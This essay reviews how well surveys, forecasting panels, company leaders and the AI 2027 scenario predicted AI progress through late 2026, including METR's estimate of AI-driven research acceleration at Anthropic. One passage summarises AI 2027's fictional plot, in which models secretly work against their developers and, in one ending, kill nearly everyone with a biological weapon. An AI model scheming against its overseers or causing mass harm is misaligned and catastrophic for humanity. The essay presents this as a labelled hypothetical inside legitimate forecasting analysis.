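Around the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid AI progress. Half of them predicted HLMI by 2030, compared with 2047 in the survey of AI researchers a year earlier.

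| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
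| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than those from Steinhardt's contest, and the median was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. They were better partly because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so many respondents had already seen its leap on FrontierMath. On Cybench, some respondents had expected companies to withhold high scores for fear of drawing attention to what their models could do in a cyberattack.

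The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies were already making about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Even from that figure, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have given at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. Confusion between a full year's revenue and the annualised rate probably explains little of the error, because among the respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly meant the annualised rate and two the full year.

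Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, giving the median estimates a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The biggest error was about biology, where respondents doubted that models could give beginners much help.

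People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate overall. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores predict performance on real work. People who disagree about this can make identical forecasts for FrontierMath and still differ by twenty years on AGI, so accurate benchmark forecasts don't establish that someone's AGI forecast is right.

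### The LEAP panel

Most of these exercises used a different set of people each time. Since June 2025, FRI has put new questions every month to a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, and their forecasts barely differ by profession.

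| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% for most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Well below 23% on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

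On FrontierMath, most of the panel was less accurate than the AI Digest respondents, who had forecast months earlier. The respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while most panellists, forecasting in the summer of 2025, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest group was younger and less distinguished, and many of its members followed AI closely enough to subscribe to a newsletter about it.

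LEAP's experts forecast AI's progress on famous mathematical problems somewhat better than the researchers surveyed in December 2024. The experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, whereas the researchers didn't expect AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. Helping is easier than solving, however, and if the chance was the same each year, 60% by 2040 implies only about a 7% chance by September 2026.

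The panel's time horizon forecasts went out of date while the survey was still open. When it opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours long. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

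The same survey also covered AGI, using a definition that excludes physical work. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. A majority of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

The median expert date is 2050, and the median superforecaster date is 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which each group gave an 80% chance. The experts' figures therefore imply a chance of roughly 40% (half of 80%) that AGI arrives by 2050. Interpolating between their published quartiles, the date with an even chance is closer to 2057. Comparisons of the headline date with Metaculus's 2030, or with the researchers' 2047 for HLMI, need to allow for this difference. Participants still gave a date more than twenty years away,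 even though they had just seen their forecasts for the year overtaken within weeks.

The panellists now expect AI to have a greater impact than they did in 2025. The institute asks them to rate its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The rise therefore can't be explained by new people joining the panel. The superforecasters' median dates for AGI and eight-hour software tasks are also now earlier than the experts'.

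Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI to beat top human forecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Their median prediction was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026, FRI announced that the best AI forecasters had probably matched top human forecasters, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

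Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human side of this comparison is a single set of forecasts from 2024. This is fair, and matching those forecasts falls short of beating them. But AI systems also held five of the top ten places in a live Metaculus contest that August, so 2028 looks cautious, if anything.

### The disputed scenario question

One LEAP result drew more argument than any other. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It initially reported that experts saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance.

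Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than how probable each scenario was. A forecaster might think there is a 60% chance that progress will be so fast that every panellist picks "rapid", and a 40% chance that none will. She could reasonably answer 100%, the most likely share, or 60%, the average share. Another forecaster might be certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". He would answer 23% even though he sees no chance of a clear-cut rapid outcome.

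A researcher from the institute defended the design, arguing that a vote in 2030 gives the institute a result on which to base payments, which a phrase like "rapid progress" does not. The design assumes that a well-informed crowd will judge the outcome sensibly. If everyone reported the average share of the vote they expected a scenario to receive, the answer would equal the chance that a randomly chosen panellist picks that scenario. That probability is meaningful, though slightly different from the one in the first report. Nothing ensured that people answered in that way, and by December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to describe shares of panellists.

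The critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less than that had no slower scenario to choose, and the label "slow" may have made the others seem more ordinary. The institute correctly replied that "best match" covers outcomes beyond either end of the range, but this means that the 28% for "slow" includes everything from slightly disappointing progress to none at all. The institute's questions about benchmarks and revenue don't have this problem, and forecasters have done badly on those.

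### Todd's audit

Todd compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with events up to October 2026. He began with his own March 2025 article, which argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and which many readers dismissed as hype. The article predicted that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028, and so far they have. It also gave rough figures for the end of 2026, and Todd judges that about three of these were on track and three or four were too slow.

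He then scored the formal forecasts he had made as a member of LEAP. Three of the five outcomes fell within his range, but he had predicted far too slow progress on the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. He had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, and AI reached 94% more than three years before that. His forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon looked about right in October. Only his revenue forecast may have been too optimistic, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026.

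In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Almost nobody foresaw the results in mathematics, though Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did in July 2025. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

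The audit covers a small number of questions, which are far from independent, and a period of unusually fast progress. Had progress been slow, the more cautious forecasters would have scored better with the same forecasts. Todd had argued publicly that AGI might be close, which gives him a reason to find that others underestimated progress, but he reports his own errors in detail and the scores are public. His finding also agrees with the results of Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, which other people ran and which covered earlier years.

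### Two mistakes about trends

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would continue at the new pace or return to the old one, so he often chose a figure halfway between them. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He also hadn't given enough weight to the possibility that it would speed up again.

The LEAP forecasts for time horizons fit this explanation closely. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours at the end of December, up from 1.5 hours in late April. That is almost exactly the seven-month trend, though the forecasters may not have calculated it that way. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

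Expecting a return to the older trend is usually sensible, because most bursts of fast growth fade, and superforecasters owe much of their success on other questions to starting from base rates. Nobody could have been sure in early 2025 that this burst would last. But by April 2026 forecasters had more than a year of further evidence, and most still predicted the slower pace.

The other mistake, though a natural one, was to treat exponential growth as linear. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who adds two points a year will predict 10% after three more years, while one who doubles the score each year will predict 32%. Todd now thinks of the step from 2% to 4% as the same size as the step from 10% to 20%.

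A benchmark score above 50% can't double, so forecasters often work with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. On FrontierMath, the best score at the end of 2024, before o3, was 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A year later it was about 40%, or 2 to 3, so the odds had grown 33-fold. If the odds had kept growing at that rate for another nine months, they would have reached about 9 to 1, a score of 90%. A straight-line projection of the score would have given only about 69%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%.

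This calculation uses two points, was made in hindsight, and would have failed if progress had stalled. But it shows that the jump from 40% to 94%, which looked like a sudden acceleration, was close to the previous year's pace. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

### Where caution was right

Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Public concern about technology rose much less than the AI Digest respondents expected.

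Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models get more impressive at the pace the optimists predict, but more useful at the pace the sceptics predict. Revenue seems to contradict this, because it grew faster than even the optimists expected. But revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of American GDP, so forecasters could miss it by a factor of two, as they did in 2025, without the error showing up in national statistics.

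The accurate forecasts of GDP and jobs don't help much in deciding whom to trust, because people with very different expectations for AGI made similar ones. LEAP's questions about 2030 will separate them better. The median expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to be 2% higher by then, whereas extending the trend would give 6.8%. The same experts expect AI to assist with 18% of working hours, while the public expects 10%.

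## Company leaders and the AI 2027 scenario

In Todd's audit, the heads of AI companies were the only group that expected too much progress, and they were only slightly off. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to eighteen. The grades in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, are much harsher. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions and marked four as missed, including one each by Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The two verdicts differ partly because these men often made narrower or more hedged predictions than people remember.

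### What the leaders said

Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". He didn't define "smarter", but the prediction was false by any reasonable definition, since in December 2025 the best models still failed most of the problems on FrontierMath and could not manage long projects alone. If "probably" meant 70%, his Brier score is 0.49. This was his second miss. In July 2020 he had told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might surpass any human by the end of that year, and would by 2027 at the latest.

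Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent here means a model that carries out a task over many steps instead of just answering. The Ledger marks the prediction as missed, which seems a little harsh, since he wrote only that the "first" agents "may" do this. General-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025, but Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $500 million a year by September and more than $2.5 billion by the following February. So agents had joined the workforce in programming roughly on time, but there was little sign of them in most other professions.

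One of Altman's less famous predictions was more accurate. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". The prediction is vague, but the proofs of autumn 2026 satisfy any fair reading of it, and most of the forecasters on the panels didn't expect such results so soon.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve, but he didn't specify whose code he meant. People were still writing most of the code across the software industry when the first deadline passed in September 2025. In October he said the 90% prediction had already come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. Outsiders disputed that claim, partly because the share depends on whether one counts throwaway scripts or only code the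 company keeps.

His larger prediction concerns "powerful AI", which he described in an October 2024 essay as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so the prediction could hardly turn out wrong. Anthropic made a firmer prediction in March 2025, telling the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline is a few months away. Models already prove theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but they are not yet at that level in most fields, so the date looks somewhat early.

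Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been the most cautious of the four, though not the most consistent. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists him among the company heads who had predicted AGI within five years, while the Ledger records his prediction as five to ten years. Both statements date from early 2025. He now says two to three years. None of these dates has arrived, and if the latest is right, five to ten years was slightly too long.

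| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020: AI vastly smarter than people | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024: smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: first agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Programming only |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | October 2025 at Anthropic, by his account; missed elsewhere |
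| Altman, June 2025: systems with novel insights | End of 2026 | Came true |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis, 2025: AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

Todd's rule amounts to multiplying a leader's waiting time by between one and three. Amodei predicted six months, and it took seven if only Anthropic counts, which fits the rule. For the industry as a whole, the rule's upper limit was eighteen months, which ended in September 2026. Musk's 2024 prediction allowed 21 months, so under the rule it has until mid-2029. Altman's two predictions needed little or no extra time. The rule does fairly well, but it allows a very wide range over long periods, since "in five years" can mean any time from five to fifteen years.

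The Ledger's tally of one success in five is also a poor summary of how well company leaders predict. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, and two of the five settled ones didn't come from company heads. One was by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The site marked this wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but Hinton had predicted how well deep learning would perform, not how many radiologists would have jobs. The other, which was the only success, was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He had said only that the chance was "at least 16%".

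### Salesmanship or inside knowledge

Company heads have reasons to give early dates. Investors will pay more for a share in technology that will transform the economy in three years than in thirty, and engineers would rather join a company that is about to succeed. But company heads also decide how much to spend on new models, and they see those models months before the public does. OpenAI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 olympiad, for example, came from a model that the public could not use.

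Both explanations predict that leaders will name earlier dates than outsiders, so we can't tell from the dates alone which is correct. Suppose a chief executive would announce AGI within three years in 95% of cases where it was that close, and in 80% of cases where it wasn't. The announcement would then favour the early date by only about 1.2 to 1. If an engineer with nothing to sell would say the same in 90% of cases where AGI was that close and 30% where it wasn't, her statement would favour the early date by 3 to 1.

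Comparing short-range and long-range predictions would help to separate the effects of inside knowledge from those of a sales motive. Inside knowledge should improve predictions about the next year, because the relevant models are already in training, but should be of little use for predictions five years out. A sales motive should distort long-range predictions the most, because nobody can check them for years. The leaders' more accurate predictions have been the short-range ones, but there are far too few of them to support a conclusion.

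Hassabis usually gives later dates than his rivals. This fits the sales explanation, because Google's profits fund DeepMind and it has less need to impress outside investors. But his dates may also be later because he is more careful or because he sets a demanding standard for AGI.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that some company researchers they respect expected automated AI research even sooner than the three of them did, and said so in private as well as in public. This suggests that the researchers believe it, but it doesn't show that they are right, because AI companies tend to attract optimists. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead give these views modest weight. They argue, reasonably, that if nobody inside the companies thought an early date possible, that would be strong evidence against it.

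Forecasts by former employees also help test whether financial incentives explain early dates. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He had no share price to protect, but he went on predicting early dates. He still has some incentive to do so, because he now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that warns about rapid AI progress, and early dates attract attention to it.

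### Kokotajlo's sketch of 2026

Kokotajlo posted a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT was released. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, says the story got many things wrong but correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning (models writing out intermediate steps), gains from letting models compute for longer, sweeping American export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million.

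He underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship by AI to split the internet into separate political territories, which has happened much less than he predicted. He predicted that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026, which is about right.

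This is an impressive record for 2021, when even Steinhardt's paid forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics over the next year. The sketch is hard to score, though, because it is a story without probabilities, and a sympathetic reader can always find parts that came true. Kokotajlo has said he wrote it almost entirely from intuition.

### The scenario

Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It gives far more numbers and follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In 2025 OpenBrain's agents are clumsy and expensive, and the company is building the largest data centres in the world. By early 2026, with help from its models, it is making progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as people alone would. Early in 2027 the models come close to automating all of OpenBrain's programming, and China steals the leading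 model.

The scenario then describes I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and gives it dates. Each model helps to build a better one, and within about a year OpenBrain goes from automated programming to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Researchers find signs that the models are working against them, somebody leaks the evidence, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control. The authors thought the first ending more likely, and said they had trouble writing a good ending that didn't rely on luck.

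*AI 2027* drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. A scenario with this much detail is certain to be wrong somewhere. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the authors tried to pick the most likely option on the main points, such as timing, and accepted that each detail was unlikely on its own. He recalls giving the specific goals the AI develops in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

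### Why 2027

The year in the title of AI 2027 was the one its authors thought most likely, or close to it, rather than their median. Lifland explains that when he wrote the first draft in early 2024, the date matched Kokotajlo's median. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was later still. They kept the date because delaying every event by a year or two would have meant rewriting much of the story, and all of them still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

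The mode comes before the median in most forecasts of this kind because there is a limit to how soon something can happen and almost none to how late. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, gives Lifland's forecast, made in August 2026, for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. He gave this a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The gap between the 50% and 90% dates is nearly 41 years, compared with about two and a half years between the 10% and 50% dates.

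Many journalists nonetheless took 2027 as the authors' median and reported each later date as a retreat from it. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, says that Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. The 2027 starting point is wrong, and the 2034 figure seems to be a date for superintelligence, a higher bar. The story was also badly out of date when it appeared in October, because Kokotajlo had by then brought his median for an Automated Coder forward to November 2027. The authors deserve some of the blame, since they put the year in the title. They added a note about modes and medians to the top of the page in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

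### How the authors graded themselves

Since the scenario contains dated figures, its authors could compare the actual pace of progress with the pace they predicted. A pace of 100% means that progress took exactly as long as predicted, and 50% means it took twice as long. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. By July 2026, with more data, they put it nearer 75%, and in August at 70 to 90%.

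| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 1 (predicted pace) | 0.66 or 1.04 |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose by only 2.5 points, while AI 2027 had predicted 13. Revenue was ahead of the forecast from the start and later far ahead, as Todd points out, even though the scenario was meant to be aggressive. The authors also thought they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. They doubted that any company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

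AI 2027 has two scores for its time horizon forecast because the original graph contained an error. The measured trend ran at 66% of the pace of the published curve, and at 104% of the pace of the curve the model would have produced if it had been plotted correctly. Forecasters should be scored on what they published, so 66% is the fair figure, though 104% is a better indication of how good the model was.

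The average also depends on how it is calculated. The 65% comes from grouping the predictions into categories before averaging. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the 65% figure, which is to their credit because it is the least flattering of the three and nobody else has graded the scenario in such detail.

They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as programming agents that act more like employees than like tools.

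AI 2027 ran perhaps a third too fast, but it was still closer than most of the panels, which expected far less progress. Its predictions for 2025 and 2026 were the easy part, since they mostly extended existing trends in computing, revenue and benchmark scores. Its most famous claim, that AI research would take off during 2027, was still untested. If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, with some allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the take-off would have run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

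### The model behind the revised dates

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The next month his group replaced the model behind the scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, and the second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all the human researchers at an AI company unnecessary. The third is the intelligence explosion, if there is one.

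For the first stage, the model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to whatever length the user thinks an Automated Coder needs. It adjusts this trend for three reasons. Computing power and staff can't keep growing at recent rates, which slows progress. AI helps with its own development, which speeds progress up. Each doubling of the time horizon may also be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

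The second stage depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Whether the third stage becomes an explosion depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. With the median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the one before, so there would be no explosion. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling is quicker than the last.

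With Lifland's settings, the main version of the old model predicted a superhuman programmer in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. Little of this five-year change came from new evidence. Two of the years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate programming. The old estimate was too high partly because the model left out diminishing returns and partly because it had a bug. Revised settings, slower assumed growth in computing power and staff, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need each added about a year.

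| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI; superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The first row has Kokotajlo's median for AGI and Lifland's for a superhuman coder, so the two columns can't be compared there.

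In April, the authors moved their dates earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate.

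By August they had a method that starts from how much AI speeds up a company's programmers and doesn't need time horizons. Kokotajlo guessed that AI multiplied their speed by 2, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

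The calculation is simple, but nobody knows the starting speed-up. A METR study had measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

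### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The biggest move came in November 2026, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but no money.

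METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

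METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Outside studies can help separate inside knowledge from salesmanship. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as AI plausibly causing progress to roughly double. Anthropic was about to sell shares and so had a strong incentive to say this, but METR, which was not selling shares, found much the same in its own study. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

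Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, roughly by adding 80% of an excess of 0.9, or 0.72, to 1. This speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

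All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder, an easier target, was January 2030.

They reached the new date by several methods. In one, they kept only the old model's runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is shaky because it relies on the model's most extreme runs just after evidence has suggested that something in the model is wrong. A simpler method, extending the recent pace of progress with no further acceleration, still gave a date before the end of 2027. Another, extrapolating from the speed-ups that staff reported, gave mid-2028. These results mostly rest on data from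 one company over about a year, so they provide little independent confirmation.

The largest correction in the December 2025 model was to reduce the estimated effect of AI on AI research before full automation. METR's estimate suggests that the reduced figure is too low, so the older model, despite its mistakes, may have been nearer the truth on this point.

### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often accept that this could come soon, but they doubt that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly master everything else, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. METR's report doesn't address that doubt. This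 argument seems right, and it counts more against the 35 to 65% estimate for all white-collar work than against the predicted date for an AI researcher.

He also thinks that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company would have strong reason to give them more of it if they became more productive. His follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the computing power for experiments, with labour unchanged, would make software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast. After allowing for extra computing power for experiments, he calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

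Third, Tadepalli questions estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. His own explainer had used 7, which was enough to produce most of the acceleration. But by his calculation, a company whose researchers were seven times as fast would rather lose 98% of them than give up its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers this kind of question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10 to 12% faster.

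The gap between 7 and 1.3 is large, partly because OpenAI asked its staff to compare the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable assistant, rather than with no AI. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be higher than the survey implies.

He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, although its research seems less automated than Anthropic's. If AI's help were now decisive, the companies with the best internal models should be increasing their lead. This is weak evidence that AI's help isn't yet decisive because, as he admits, Anthropic and OpenAI may still be well ahead with models they haven't released.

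The AI Futures Project does not seem to have answered him publicly by early December. Its straight-line projection partly addresses the objections about credit, since the projection depends on the speed of progress, not its cause. But the cause affects how long the pace can last. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, but it can't keep doubling its experimental computing power ahead of trend for many years.

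Others accept much of the evidence but not the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why people needed METR's report to change their minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Many people had presumably discounted the companies' statements as salesmanship, and in this case they seem to have discounted them too heavily.

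## Predictions of what AI would not do by a given date

A prediction that AI will not do something by the end of 2029 can be proved wrong at any time before then, but it can't be proved right until the deadline passes. A prediction that AI will do it can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes, so among predictions that are still open, only the sceptics' can already have failed. Many sceptics also gave no deadline, which makes their record harder to score than the enthusiasts'.

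### Dreyfus and the methods of the 1960s

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 studying AI at RAND, which published his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the next year (Dreyfus 1965). He compared AI researchers to alchemists who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. He had also collected several short-range forecasts that failed. In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected that within about two years a machine would be able to read a whole page at a glance. Two years later, the best estimates Yehoshua Bar-Hillel knew of put such a machine another five years away, and those failed too. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963.

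Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. Programs relied on search, which he called "counting out". A chess player first notices that a rook is undefended, without inspecting every piece, and then counts out moves. Dreyfus argued that people rely on this sense of what matters in most of life, and that nobody could write it down as rules. He sorted intelligent activities by whether a digital computer could do them without this sense.

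| Activity | Dreyfus's view of digital computers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
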